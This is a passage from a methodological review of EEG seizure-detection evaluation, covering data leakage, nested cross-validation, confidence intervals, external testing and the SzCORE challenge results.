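| Kartali and colleagues, thresholds chosen to balance errors | 72.0% | 0.62 | 15 |
| Kartali and colleagues, thresholds chosen for sensitivity | 78.0% | 1.59 | 38 |

The best sensitivity, 78%, comes with 38 false alarms a day. CHB-MIT patients average about five seizures a day, so staff would answer roughly ten false alarms for every seizure the detector found. Kartali and colleagues report the correct pair of figures in their abstract, but their conclusion pairs the 78% with 0.62 false alarms an hour, which belongs to a different threshold.

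The two studies are less comparable than they appear in the table because they score detections differently. Ali and colleagues count a seizure as found only if the detection covers at least 70% of it, and they join detections only when the gap between them is ten seconds or less. Kartali and colleagues use the SzCORE rules, which are more lenient on both points, so the comparison favours their network.

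More seriously, Kartali and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test patient using that patient's own results. A hospital could not do this for a new patient because it would not yet have seen that patient's seizures. The split kept the test patients out of training, but their labels were still used to set the thresholds, so the reported 78% sensitivity at 1.59 false alarms an hour is optimistic.

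They also left patient chb06 out of the averages because, they said, nearly all of chb06's seizures were too short for their method. Including chb06 lowers the 72.0% to about 69% and raises the false alarms from 0.62 to about 0.76 an hour. Ali's detector found nine of chb06's ten seizures, but with around 15 false alarms an hour.

Averages over patients do not show how uneven the results are. With five groups, Ali's detector found every seizure in 11 of the 24 cases but none of the 20 in chb15 and one of the 27 in chb12. Overall, it found 99 of 175 seizures, or 57%. Without those two cases, it would have found 98 of 128, or 77%. Kartali and colleagues note that some published studies excluded several of the hardest cases, including chb12, which a reader who sees only the final percentage would not know.

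Wang and colleagues used a nearly strict split and reported an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.471 for their own network. The best pre-trained network they compared it with reached 0.208, below the 0.285 of a method with hand-designed features. All these patients came from a single hospital, and results usually fall further on recordings from another hospital.

### Checks to apply to a paper

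- Find the number of test patients. "We used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing", with no mention of patients, most likely describes a segment-wise split.
- Read the methods in order. The division into patients should come before balancing, feature selection and any rescaling that uses more than one recording.
- Compare the patients, seizures and hours in the results with those in the public dataset. The paper should name whatever it left out and give a reason that does not depend on the detector's performance.
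- Check whether the test used whole recordings. Precision or accuracy from balanced windows says little about a ward.
- Look for results per patient. On CHB-MIT, a patient-wise test normally includes a few very poor ones, so uniform scores near 100% are suspicious.
- Look at the spread between rounds. Differences of a fraction of a point suggest that every round had the same patients on both sides.
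- For a personal model, check that every test recording is later than every training recording.
- If the code is public, look for the function that makes the split. In the Python library scikit-learn, `GroupKFold` keeps each patient together if the developer passes it the patient identifiers, while `KFold` ignores patients. Song reports that only 23% of the newborn studies stated that their code was available, so for most papers the written description is all a reader has.

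## Tuning, repeating runs and measuring uncertainty

A study can pass all of these checks and still report an inflated score if the researchers used the test patients' results to choose when to stop training, which version of the network to keep or where to set the alarm threshold. Those choices tune the detector to the test patients, even though none of their EEG was in the training data.

Suppose a group builds ten versions of a detector, each of which would find 60% of seizures in the long run, and tests them all on the same 50 seizures. Each result will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. If the ten errors are independent, the best version will score about 71% on average. Real versions tend to miss the same seizures, so the best score is usually closer to 60%, but any excess is still due to chance.

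### Choosing on the test patients

The most common case is early stopping. After each pass through the training data, the software scores the network on a validation group and keeps the weights from the best pass. This is harmless if the test patients are different. But ordinary cross-validation has only a training group and a test group in each round, so many researchers use the test patients to decide when to stop training. Wang and colleagues found this problem in a published protocol for another EEG task, recognising a person's reaction to a computer's error. The protocol used its ten test participants as the validation group, so each score would have come from the pass that worked best on those ten people. Wang and colleagues instead held out some of the training data for validation.

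Wang and colleagues disclose a different kind of leak in their own seizure results. In each round, they set the threshold at the median score of the seizure windows in the test fold, so that at least half of those windows would exceed it. Their largest network then raised 1.02 false alarms an hour, against 2.14 for the best method that wasn't a version of their network. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors at the same sensitivity, which is the only use they claim for the figure. It doesn't predict performance on a ward, where nobody knows the median score of future seizures. Kartali and colleagues went further and chose a threshold for each test patient.

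In *Spatiotemporal Hyperedges for EEG Seizure Detection and Prediction* (2026), the researchers followed the cleaner procedure of choosing the network's settings, the version to keep and the threshold on the development patients, then applying them unchanged to the test patients.

### Nested cross-validation, step by step

In a small dataset, nested cross-validation keeps these choices away from the test patients by running one cross-validation inside another. With 40 patients, five outer groups and four inner groups, it works as follows:

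1. Set aside 8 patients as the test group.
2. Divide the other 32 into four groups of 8.
3. For each candidate setting of the network, train on three of these groups and use the fourth to decide when to stop. Repeat until each of the four groups has had that role.
4. Choose the setting and the alarm threshold that did best on average over the four inner groups.
5. Train a network with that setting on all 32 patients, for the number of passes that the inner rounds suggested, and test it once on the 8 patients set aside.
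6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with each of the other four test groups.

With six candidate settings, the researchers train 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 networks in the inner rounds and five more in step 5, for a total of 125. Ordinary cross-validation would need 30. Running everything with three random seeds raises the total to 375.

The result estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of settings. The chosen settings may differ across the five rounds, and if they differ a lot, there is probably too little data to choose between them. To build the detector for a hospital, the developer applies steps 2 to 5 to all 40 patients.

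### What nesting changed in 100,000 models

Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, compared five data-partitioning schemes by training more than 100,000 networks. The three main tasks were distinguishing people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people, distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease and those with frontotemporal dementia from healthy people, and recognising which fist a person was moving or imagining moving. None of these tasks was seizure detection. The Parkinson's data came from 81 people.

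| Scheme | Keeps each person on one side of the split | Stops training on people outside the test | Networks trained for 81 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random groups of windows | No | No | 10 |
| Ten groups of people | Yes | No | 10 |
| Leave one person out | Yes | No | 81 |
| Nested, ten outer and ten inner groups | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| Nested, one person left out at each level | Yes | Yes | 81 × 80 = 6,480 |

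These counts are for one network design on one task. Del Pup and colleagues used four designs and did not tune settings within the nested cross-validation. They used the inner groups only to decide when to stop training, then tested every resulting network on the outer group.

The next table gives results for two of the designs when the researchers left out one person at a time. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class's windows that the network classifies correctly, averaged over the classes. The nested figures are calculated from the relative changes that Del Pup and colleagues report.

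| Task (score from guessing) | Network | Median balanced accuracy, not nested | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease (50%) | ShallowConvNet | 99% | 88% |
| | DeepConvNet | 100% | 82% |
| Dementia (33%) | ShallowConvNet | 88% | 63% |
| | DeepConvNet | 91% | 52% |
| Fist movements (25%) | ShallowConvNet | 59% | 54% |
| | DeepConvNet | 59% | 52% |

The leak was largest in the disease tasks, probably because every window from one person has the same label. If training stops when the network classifies that person best, it will often stop when the network happens to give the right diagnosis. In the fist task, each person supplies all four classes, much as a seizure patient supplies both seizure and non-seizure windows. Nesting lowered the median in that task by two to seven points across the four designs. This result is the study's closest guide to seizure detection, though a loose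 one, because a seizure detector also needs an alarm threshold.

Testing on groups of people made the leak smaller. With ten groups, nesting lowered ShallowConvNet's median from 85% to 77% for Parkinson's disease, and by only one percentage point each for dementia and fist movements. Some of the drop may not come from the leak, because the nested networks trained on about 81% of the people instead of 90%.

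Nesting also changed which design looked best. ShallowConvNet, the smallest of the four, led on all three tasks with nesting, whereas DeepConvNet had led on Parkinson's disease and EEGNet on dementia without it. A developer who compares designs with a leaky scheme may therefore pick a larger network that performs worse.

A separate validation group does not help if researchers can try several and keep the best. Del Pup and colleagues calculated what DeepConvNet would have scored if they had picked the most favourable inner split for each test person. The medians were 100% for Parkinson's disease, 99% for dementia and 64% for fist movements, at least as high as the scores without nesting. Their own study has a smaller weakness of this kind, because they chose each network's learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, from validation results in the nested runs, where a test person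 in one round was a validation person in others.

They recommend leaving out one person at both levels for datasets of up to 20 people, leaving out one person at the outer level and using ten groups at the inner level for up to 50, and using ten groups at both levels for larger datasets. This means training 182 networks for Siena's 14 patients, 230 for CHB-MIT's 23 and 100 for the Temple corpus. Leaving out one patient at both levels of the Temple corpus would require more than 450,000 networks. With several hundred patients, a fixed validation group is usually enough, as in the small network that Mohammadi and Zarei trained on the Temple corpus.

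### Three sources of variation

Even a clean score would change if the researchers repeated the study. A paper that reports "0.41 ± 0.17" has to state what changed between runs, because the meaning of the spread depends on it.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What the spread shows |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training data | All the patients | Luck in training |
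| The training patients | The seed and the test patients | How much the detector depends on whose data it learned from |
| The test patients | The trained network | How much the score depends on whom the researchers tested |

The paper by Wang and colleagues contains an example of each. For emotion recognition, they tested on the same 23 people and changed only the seed. Their smallest network scored 0.589 with a standard deviation of 0.005. For the error-reaction task, they kept the seed and the ten test people and changed the training group, which gave 0.636 with a standard deviation of 0.014. For seizure detection, the five rounds had different test patients and partly different training patients, and the score was 0.413 with a standard deviation of 0.174. These results show how misleading it would be to report the spread over seeds as if it covered new patients, though they don't prove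 that patients matter 30 times as much as seeds, because the tasks and measures differ.

### What repeated runs reveal

Published measurements of seed variation in EEG networks vary widely, although neither network below detects seizures. *Hypnos* (2026), on a model of sleep recordings, reports standard deviations over three seeds of 0.05% to 1.2% of the average score on sleep staging and apnoea detection. *SCVCNet* (2023), on a network that estimates mental workload, reports a standard deviation of accuracy over 20 seeds of 1.8% in one test and 3.3% in another.

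The spread can be wider when the signal is weak. *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence for Cross-Subject Auditory-Evoked EEG Vowel Perception Decoding* (2026) tested whether networks could identify from the EEG which vowel a person had heard. EEGNet averaged 20.0% over five seeds, which is close to chance, but single seeds ranged from 18.3% to 23.6%. Reporting only the best seed might have made the network look slightly successful when it had learned nothing useful.

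Some of the largest reported differences between seeds also include the effect of dividing the data differently. *LibEER* (2024), a comparison of emotion-recognition models, found differences of about 20% between seeds for one model, but the seed also determined how the software divided the data. In the study by Del Pup and colleagues, DeepConvNet's median accuracy for Parkinson's disease ranged from 53% to 74% over five seeds, and each seed put different people in the ten groups. Developers can separate these effects by using one seed to divide the patients and another for training.

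Repeating a run with new seeds shows whether a result depends on luck in training. It does not reveal errors in the expert labels, how the detector would perform on patients at another hospital, or leakage, which inflates the score in every run. Repeating a run with the same seed only tests whether the software is reproducible. *Reference Coordinates, Output Perturbations, and Information Loss in EEG Decoding* (2026) describes two such repeats, which matched the originals bit for bit. This confirms that the software is reproducible, but the original results could still have been lucky.

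Published work often reports three runs, but three give a poor estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.5 to 6 times the measured value with three runs, 0.6 to 2.9 times with five, and 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. Five runs are a sensible minimum for a detector's main result, and ten are better if training takes little compute. The paper should list every run's score, or at least the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, and should state what changed between runs.

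The best run should not be reported as the main result because its expected score rises with the number of runs. On average, the best of five runs is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.9 above. With a standard deviation of 3.3 points, the best of 20 runs would score about six points above the mean with no improvement in the method.

A hospital installs a single detector, so the developer should decide before testing how to produce it from the five training runs, for instance by taking the run with the best validation score or by averaging the five networks' outputs. The developer should then report that detector's test result alongside the average over runs.

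### Confidence intervals from resampling patients

Seizures from one patient tend to resemble each other, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss the next. The standard formula for the confidence interval of a percentage treats every seizure as an independent trial, so the interval is too narrow.

The patient bootstrap avoids this assumption by treating the patient as the unit. Mohammadi and Zarei had 43 test patients from the Temple corpus. Their software drew 43 patients at random with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. Each draw included all of that patient's seizures and false alarms. The software calculated the sensitivity for this new group and repeated the whole process 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gave the confidence interval.

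SeizureTransformer found 195 of the 340 seizure events, or 57%. The standard formula gives an interval of 52% to 63%, while resampling patients gives 40% to 72%, about three times as wide. The estimated false alarm rate was 16.7 per day, with an interval of 10.2 to 24.4.

Bootstrap intervals are less trustworthy with very few patients, because the bootstrap only resamples those patients. On Siena, with 14 patients, another detector found 26 of 47 seizures (55%), with an interval of 33% to 81%, and even that may be too narrow. The interval also covers only one trained network, so it leaves out the variation from retraining with another seed or on other patients.

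### The design effect and the number of patients

Before collecting data, a developer can estimate how much information a set of seizures will contain by using the design effect. It is the factor by which similarity within patients inflates the variance of the estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of seizures per patient, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on two seizures from the same patient. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the detector always finds either all or none of a patient's seizures.

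The test set of the 2025 SzCORE challenge had 398 seizures from 65 patients, or about six each. If we assume that the correlation between seizures from the same patient, ρ, is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.5. The 398 seizures carry as much information as 398 / 2.5, or about 159, independent ones. For a detector that finds 60% of the seizures, the 95% interval widens from 55–65% to about 52–68%.

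| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent seizures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 398 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 265 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 159 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 114 |
| 1 | 6 | 66 |

The formula assumes that every patient has about the same number of seizures. When a few patients have most of the seizures, m must be multiplied by 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of the number of seizures per patient divided by its mean. If c is 1 in the example, the design effect rises to 4.3 and the equivalent number of independent seizures falls to about 93. SeizureTransformer's two intervals on the Temple corpus imply a design effect of around nine, which makes its 340 events equivalent to about 37 independent ones.

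Adding patients therefore improves precision much more than adding seizures from the same patients. If ρ is 0.3, even a patient with hundreds of seizures provides at most as much information as 3.3 independent seizures (1/0.3). Ten patients with 40 seizures each are equivalent to about 31 independent seizures, whereas 100 patients with four each are equivalent to about 211. To measure a sensitivity of 85% to within five percentage points either way, a study needs about 196 independent seizures. At six seizures per patient, it needs about 490 seizures from 82 patients.

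The correlation can also change whether a detector passes. The model claim for an epilepsy monitoring unit required at least 40 seizures from 20 patients, with the lower end of the interval above 70%. A detector that finds 34 of 40 seizures (85%) just passes if the seizures are independent. With two seizures per patient and a ρ of 0.3, the 40 seizures provide about as much information as 31 independent ones, and the lower end falls to roughly 66%. A developer planning such a trial should recruit more patients than the minimum.

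### When a detector raises no false alarms

If a detector produces no false alarms in n days of recording, its true false-alarm rate may still be above zero, but with 95% confidence it is at most about 3/n per day. This limit, known as the "rule of three", is the rate at which the chance of no false alarms is 5%. If alarms occur independently at a rate of r per day, the chance of none in n days is e^(−rn), which equals 0.05 when rn is about 3.

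| Recording without a false alarm | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 36 per day |
| 1 day | 3 per day |
| 10 days | 0.3 per day |
| 30 days | 0.1 per day |

Recordings in the Temple corpus average about two hours per patient. If a detector raises no false alarms in that time, we can infer almost nothing about how many it would raise during a night on the ward. False alarms tend to come from particular patients, so 30 days of recording from one patient with few false alarms are much weaker evidence than one day from each of 30 patients.

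The same rule applies to patients and seizures. If none of 20 patients has a false alarm, up to about 15% of similar patients could still have one over the same length of recording. A detector that finds all of 30 independent seizures could still miss up to about 10% in the long run.

### Comparing two detectors

When two detectors process the same recordings, the comparison should be paired, using the difference between their scores on each patient. Hard patients lower both scores, and taking the difference removes much of that shared variation. Comparing two separate confidence intervals ignores the pairing, so the intervals can overlap even when one detector is consistently better.

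A paired bootstrap draws patients as before, but scores both detectors on the same drawn group and records the difference. Mohammadi and Zarei used it to compare each detector's results on original and distorted recordings. SeizureTransformer's F1 score on the Temple corpus had an interval from 46% to 73%, but with the paired method they could still establish that certain filters caused a drop of only seven points.

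Two common tests give a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the detectors were equally good:

- *The sign-flip test* randomly reverses the sign of each patient's difference many times and counts how often the average is as far from zero as the real one. With six patients who all favour the same detector, only 2 of the 64 possible sign patterns are as extreme, so p is 0.03. With five patients, p can't fall below 0.06, however large the difference.
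- *The Wilcoxon signed-rank test* ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of those that favour each detector. One patient with an enormous difference therefore can't decide the result.

Some common tests are unsuitable. McNemar's test, which compares the seizures that only one detector found, treats every seizure as independent. A t-test on the scores from ten folds treats the folds as independent, although any two training sets share eight ninths of their patients. Del Pup and colleagues calculated no p-values for similar reasons.

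Running several seeds does not add patients, so each person's results can be averaged over the seeds before statistical testing. *Reference Coordinates, Output Perturbations, and Information Loss in EEG Decoding* did this, which kept its sample sizes at 10 and 21 people. The choice of seed still affected the results. One difference between the paper's method and a control was +0.007 with the first seed, −0.021 with the second and −0.011 with the third.

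Comparing many detectors raises the chance of a false finding. Dan and colleagues first applied the Friedman test, which ranks all the detectors within each patient and checks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would allow, to the challenge entries. They then compared the top-ranked entry with each of the others, using the Wilcoxon test with the Holm correction. With 27 comparisons, this correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/27, the next below 0.05/26, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. They also reported Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen score from one detector is higher than one from the other, minus the probability that it is lower. They treated values within 0.147 of zero as negligible. The entry with the best average F1 and the one with the best average rank did not differ significantly.

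Mohammadi and Zarei made 288 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. They counted a drop only if the whole interval lay below zero and the F1 score fell by at least two points. If no distortion had any effect, about seven of the 288 intervals would lie below zero by chance. They counted 89 drops, so chance alone doesn't explain the overall pattern, though a few of the individual drops may be false positives.

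A non-significant difference does not show that two detectors are equally good, because a test with few patients detects only large differences. A developer needs a non-inferiority test, like the one used for Persyst 14, to claim that one detector is no worse than another.

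## Testing on data from other hospitals

Patient-wise splits and patient-level confidence intervals estimate how a detector will perform on new patients from the hospital that supplied its training data. Another hospital has different patients, amplifiers and annotators. Measuring performance there requires an external test, which runs the finished detector, without changes, on recordings from a hospital that took no part in its development.

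### What makes a test external

A test is external if it meets five conditions:

- The developer fixes the network, filters, alarm threshold and clean-up rules before anyone runs the detector on the test recordings.
- No test patient appears in the data behind the detector, including the data behind a pre-trained network.
- The recordings come from another hospital.
- That hospital uses different recording equipment.
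- Experts mark the seizures without seeing the detector's output.

The first condition rules out raising the threshold after seeing the false alarms on the new recordings. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson met it by keeping LookAroundNet's threshold unchanged when they tested on Siena and SeizeIT1. They also tested on new patients from the Temple corpus and from the company Kvikna's home recordings. Those tests are useful but not external, because the network had trained on recordings from both sources.

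The condition about labels also applies to the choice of recordings. Temple's compilers picked files partly with older detection software, so detectors that miss the same seizures as that software probably score too well on the corpus.

### Weaker substitutes

Many published tests meet only some of the conditions. The table runs from the strongest kind of evidence to the weakest.

| Test | What remains unknown |
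|---|---|
| An independent group runs the frozen detector on private recordings from another hospital | Performance at a third hospital |
| The developer runs the frozen detector on a public dataset from another hospital | Whether the developer tried several versions, or left out datasets with poor results |
| The developer adjusts the threshold on some patients at the new hospital and tests on others | Performance without local adjustment |
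| The developer tests on new patients from the training hospital | The effect of everything that differs between hospitals |
| The developer tests on later recordings of the training patients | Performance on any new patient |
| The developer tests on artificial signals | Whether the detector works on EEG |

A paper's title may not reveal which kind of test it used. *Epileptic Seizure Detection and Prediction from EEG Data* (Jayanti and Jain, 2025) has "clinical validation" in its subtitle. Jayanti and Jain write in the abstract that they evaluated the approach on CHB-MIT, but in the discussion section they state that the detection accuracies, 90.9% to 94.0%, come from synthetic EEG-like data. They designed these data so that 6% of the windows were seizures, and the two models that scored 94% detected none of them.

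Jayanti and Jain's logistic regression model found 89.6% of the synthetic seizure windows and had an accuracy of 90.9%. Those two figures imply that only about 39% of the windows it marked were seizures. They say the detectors still need full validation on the real CHB-MIT recordings.

### The SzCORE challenge

The 2025 SzCORE challenge, at the top of the table, tested detectors on recordings that no entrant had seen (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025, *SzCORE as a benchmark*). Entrants could train on any data they liked. They submitted a finished detector as a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, and the organisers ran it on the recordings. Nineteen teams or individuals sent in 30 entries by February 2025. One had a broken link and another crashed, which left 28.

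The test recordings came from the monitoring unit of the Filadelfia epilepsy centre in Dianalund, Denmark. They cover 65 patients, 4,360 hours and 398 seizures, or about 2.2 seizures per patient per day. Each patient had between 18 and 98 hours of EEG. The median age was 34, and eight patients were children. Three board-certified neurophysiologists marked the seizures independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

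SeizureTransformer won with an average F1 of 32%. On a typical day it would find about 0.8 seizures, miss 1.4 and raise 1.3 false alarms. The table compares it with some contrasting entries, scored with the SzCORE rules and averaged over patients.

| Entry | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | 37% | 29% | 32% | 1.3 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 58% | 21% | 30% | 14 |
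| S4Seizure v2 | 30% | 25% | 27% | 2 |
| S4Seizure v3 | 56% | 14% | 22% | 13 |
| HySEIZa v1 | 60% | 15% | 24% | 13 |
| Random Forest | 5% | 4% | 5% | 1 |
| ConvNet | 75% | 1% | 3% | 163 |

The two S4Seizure rows show the same method with different alarm thresholds. Lowering the threshold nearly doubled the sensitivity and multiplied the false alarms by about six, while F1 changed by only five points.

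No entry came close to the target in the earlier example claim for a monitoring unit, which was to find 85% of seizures with at most three false alarms a day. Only three entries found more than 85% of the seizures, and each raised at least 237 false alarms a day.

Nearly every team had reported a much higher F1 on data it chose than it scored in the challenge. S4Seizure's developers had reported 62–70%, but its three versions scored 22–27%. The random forest fell from 80% to 5%, ConvNet from 80–90% to 3%, and STORM, a large pre-trained network, from 76% to 2%. Two teams had reported ranges wide enough to include their challenge scores. The range for zhu-transformer was 11–51% and it scored 19%, and the range for EEGWaveNet was 2–31% and it scored 2%.

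Part of this gap arises because F1 falls when seizures are rarer, even if a detector's sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same. Seizures are about 30 times as frequent in Temple's test recordings (64 a day after SzCORE's merging and splitting) as in the Danish ones. A detector with the sensitivity and false alarm rate of S4Seizure v3, 56% and 13 a day, would make about 36 correct detections a day on Temple's test recordings, for a precision of 73% and an F1 of 64%. On the Danish recordings, it would make 1.2 correct detections a day and the same 13 false ones, for an F1 of 15%. (The published figure is 22% because the organisers averaged over patients.)

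Some of the gap is real, though. SeizureTransformer found 57% of the seizures in the Temple test recordings and 37% in Denmark.

HySEIZa v1 had the best average rank across patients, 9.3 out of 28, although it was only sixth by F1. SeizureTransformer's average rank was 12.0 because it scored very well on some patients and zero on others. HySEIZa v1 did not differ significantly from seven other entries, and these eight were also the top eight by F1, with scores from 19% to 32%. The challenge therefore identifies a leading group more reliably than a winner.

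The top five entries all had an F1 of zero on 15 of the 65 patients (23%). Dan and colleagues attribute this to unusual EEG patterns in those patients. Shared training data could be another reason. All five entries were trained on the Temple corpus, and two are versions of S4Seizure, so their results are not independent. Leaving out the 15 patients would raise SeizureTransformer's average F1 to about 42%.

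Together, the 28 entries detected all but one of the 398 seizures, so at least some of the weaker entries found seizures in these 15 patients. But an entry with more than 200 false alarms a day will detect many seizures by chance, so this result is less encouraging than it sounds.

Short seizures were harder to detect. The hard seizures, which fewer than a quarter of the entries found, had a median length of 48 seconds, against 118 seconds for the easy ones, which more than three quarters found. Dan and colleagues suggest that a short seizure often lasts less time than the networks' input windows, which ranged from 1 to 600 seconds. Chance must also contribute, because a noisy detector is more likely to flag a longer seizure by accident. Time of day made little difference, with about 23% of the hard seizures and 28% of the easy ones happening at night.

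For 91% of the false alarms, fewer than a quarter of the 28 entries raised the same alarm. Dan and colleagues conclude that false alarms mostly come from the quirks of each algorithm and not from artefacts that mislead every detector. The 91% supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because six entries, each with more than 150 false alarms a day, produced roughly three quarters of all the false alarms. An alarm raised by all six and no others would still count as low agreement, since six is less than a quarter of 28. The 91% therefore mostly reflects the bad detectors, and the best ones may still share many of their mistakes.

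### Testing the challenge's claims

In the abstract of the 2026 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Dan and colleagues write that a comparison with earlier challenges and commercial systems indicates that the best algorithm "surpassed prior methods". The winner of the earlier challenge, Neureka, found 12% of seizures at 1.44 false alarms a day, but on other recordings and with stricter scoring. For commercial software, the paper cites an F1 of 44.1% for Encevis 1.7, compared with 32% for the best algorithm. The Encevis figure comes from a different dataset with slightly more lenient scoring, so it does not prove that Encevis is better, but it also does not support the claim that the best algorithm surpassed it.

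The wording made more sense in the 2025 version, which reported an F1 of 43% for SeizureTransformer. The 2026 version reports a lower score but makes the same claim.

Every patient in the test had at least one seizure visible in the EEG. The test therefore did not directly measure false alarm rates in patients who turn out not to have epilepsy, whom monitoring units also admit. All the recordings also came from one hospital with one model of amplifier. Dan and colleagues acknowledge this and want to add data from several centres.

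Ranking by F1 also shaped the submissions by giving teams a reason to set a high threshold. When there are only two seizures a day, one extra false alarm a day lowers precision a lot. A doctor reviewing recordings offline might prefer DeepSOZ-HEM, which found 58% of the seizures, to SeizureTransformer, which found 37%, even though DeepSOZ-HEM raised ten times as many false alarms.

The organisers have kept the platform open to new entries, so later detectors may beat 32%, the best result as of February 2025. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson published a newer detector, LookAroundNet, in January 2026. In their comparison, it beat SeizureTransformer on Temple, but SeizureTransformer had the higher F1 for whole seizures on SeizeIT1. LookAroundNet found many more of the seizures in SeizeIT1 with less than one extra false alarm a day, which many hospitals would consider a good trade.

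### Results on several datasets

The challenge tested detectors as their developers had built them. *Benchmark of EEG-based seizure detection algorithms with SzCORE* instead found 19 papers on subject-independent detectors with public training data and rebuilt three of the algorithms. With standard scoring, the three had sensitivities above 90% but precisions of only 10–40%, and the results differed substantially from the published ones. The researchers suspect that seizure frequency explains some of the variation between datasets. Three of 19 is a small sample, and a rebuilt algorithm can perform worse than the original because the paper left out details. But a hospital that wanted to use a published method without public code would have the same problem.

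The measures change at different rates for EventNet, which a group other than its developers has tested on several sources. The Temple and Siena figures come from Mohammadi and Zarei, who pooled all seizures, and the Danish figures come from the challenge, which averaged over patients. Both groups apparently used the same released network, which had been trained only on Temple patients outside the test set.

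| Test recordings | Seizures per day | Sensitivity | False alarms per day | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple, new patients | 64 | 64% | 11 | 71% |
| Siena | 8 | 55% | 7 | 46% |
| Filadelfia | 2.2 | 60% | 20 | 14% |

In Denmark, EventNet's sensitivity hardly changed, but its F1 score fell by four fifths, mostly because seizures were rarer there. A reader who saw only the F1 score would think EventNet had stopped working, although on a ward it would still find the usual share of seizures, with about twice as many false alarms.

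In *PySeizure*, Chybowski, Abdullateef and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on either the CHB-MIT or the Temple dataset and averaged their outputs. On new patients from the training dataset, the AUROC was 0.904 for CHB-MIT and 0.864 for Temple. It was 0.615 after training on CHB-MIT and testing on Temple, and 0.644 in the other direction (standard deviation 0.167 over three folds), where guessing gives 0.5. The abstract describes this as "strong cross-dataset generalisation" and reports 0.762 for training on Temple and testing on CHB-MIT, but the results table lists 0.644.

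The same tables list identical accuracy and sensitivity for model after model. This would happen if the software had averaged the shares of seizure and non-seizure windows classified correctly, weighted by the number of windows in each class, because that average equals accuracy. The "sensitivity" column therefore probably doesn't show the share of seizure windows that the models detected.

Testing on several datasets also shows which of them is a good substitute for data from a monitoring unit. Dan and colleagues ran challenge entries on other datasets, excluding any that an entry had trained on, and checked how well each dataset reproduced the Danish ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for an unrelated one, was 0.82 for SeizeIT1, 0.73 for Siena and 0.54 for Temple. A developer who chooses between detectors by their Temple scores may well pick the wrong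 one for a monitoring unit. Mohammadi and Zarei report that SeizeIT1 is no longer available to new users.

SeizUnet's results in that comparison show why evaluators should check where a dataset comes from. The model scored 32% on SeizeIT1 but only 11% on data from Denmark. It was trained on SeizeIT2, and the Leuven group that compiled SeizeIT1 also compiled that dataset. The two datasets may therefore share a hospital, and the 32% may not be a fully external result.

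### Why performance falls

A child's normal EEG differs from an adult's. Mohammadi and Zarei trained a small network, EEGNet, on Temple patients and tested it on recordings from two other hospitals. It raised 7 false alarms a day on the adults from Siena and 74 a day on the children and young people in CHB-MIT. EEGWaveNet, trained on CHB-MIT, raised 140 false alarms a day on the Siena adults.

These datasets differ in more than the patients' ages. When the researchers filtered very slow and very fast activity out of the recordings before running EEGWaveNet, its false alarms fell by 54–81%. EEGWaveNet has no filter of its own against slow drift, so much of the apparent difference between children and adults came from the missing filter.

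The CHB-MIT dataset stores only voltage differences between neighbouring electrodes, while many detectors expect each electrode's voltage relative to the average. Software can calculate the differences from 19 electrode voltages but can't recover those voltages from the differences, because the 18 stored channels contain only 16 independent values. Dan and colleagues therefore could not run any of the challenge entries on CHB-MIT. If a developer approximates the voltages instead, errors in the approximation can affect the test results.

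Detached electrodes affect some networks much more than others. Setting both occipital electrodes, at the back of the head, to zero lowered EEGNet's F1 by 29 points on Siena and SeizureTransformer's by two points on Temple.

As the paste under an electrode dries, contact worsens and slow, random voltages appear on the channel. When Mohammadi and Zarei added such noise, with peaks of 200 microvolts, to the Temple recordings, SeizureTransformer's sensitivity fell from 57% to 6%.

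The cause is the step in which the software rescales each channel to a common size by dividing it by its standard deviation. If the EEG has standard deviation σ_s and the added noise σ_n, the EEG reaches the network multiplied by

g = 1 / √(1 + σ_n² / σ_s²)

With noise three times as large as the EEG, g is 1/√10, or about 0.32, so a seizure appears about a third of its real size. Filtering afterward removes the slow noise but does not restore the seizure's size. For SeizureTransformer, the researchers measured a median g of 0.27 at 200 microvolts. Filtering before rescaling would mostly prevent the problem.

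This failure is dangerous because it makes the detector sound fewer alarms. False alarms fell to 4% of their usual rate, which a ward could easily mistake for an improvement.

**Amplifier settings.** Hospitals export recordings with different filters. A filter that keeps only 1–40 hertz cut SeizureTransformer's F1 on Temple from 62% to 44%, even though most seizure activity lies within that range. Weak 60-hertz hum from the power line, combined with a filter for 50 hertz, changed no detector's F1 by more than four points. But strong hum lowered the sensitivity of EventNet, which has no filters, from 64% to 49%.

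**Artefacts.** When Mohammadi and Zarei added broadband noise like that from a poor amplifier, EventNet's false alarms multiplied by 17 on Siena but by no more than five on Temple. The same artefact can therefore be tolerable at one hospital and cause more false alarms than staff can handle at another. Dan and colleagues point out that some of the Danish patients wore portable equipment and could move around, which adds muscle and movement artefacts that are rare in patients lying in bed.

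All of these disturbances are simulated. The researchers chose the strength of each one from general knowledge of EEG and did not measure how often such disturbances occur in hospitals. The experiments show how a detector can fail, but not how much of the drop in Denmark came from each cause.

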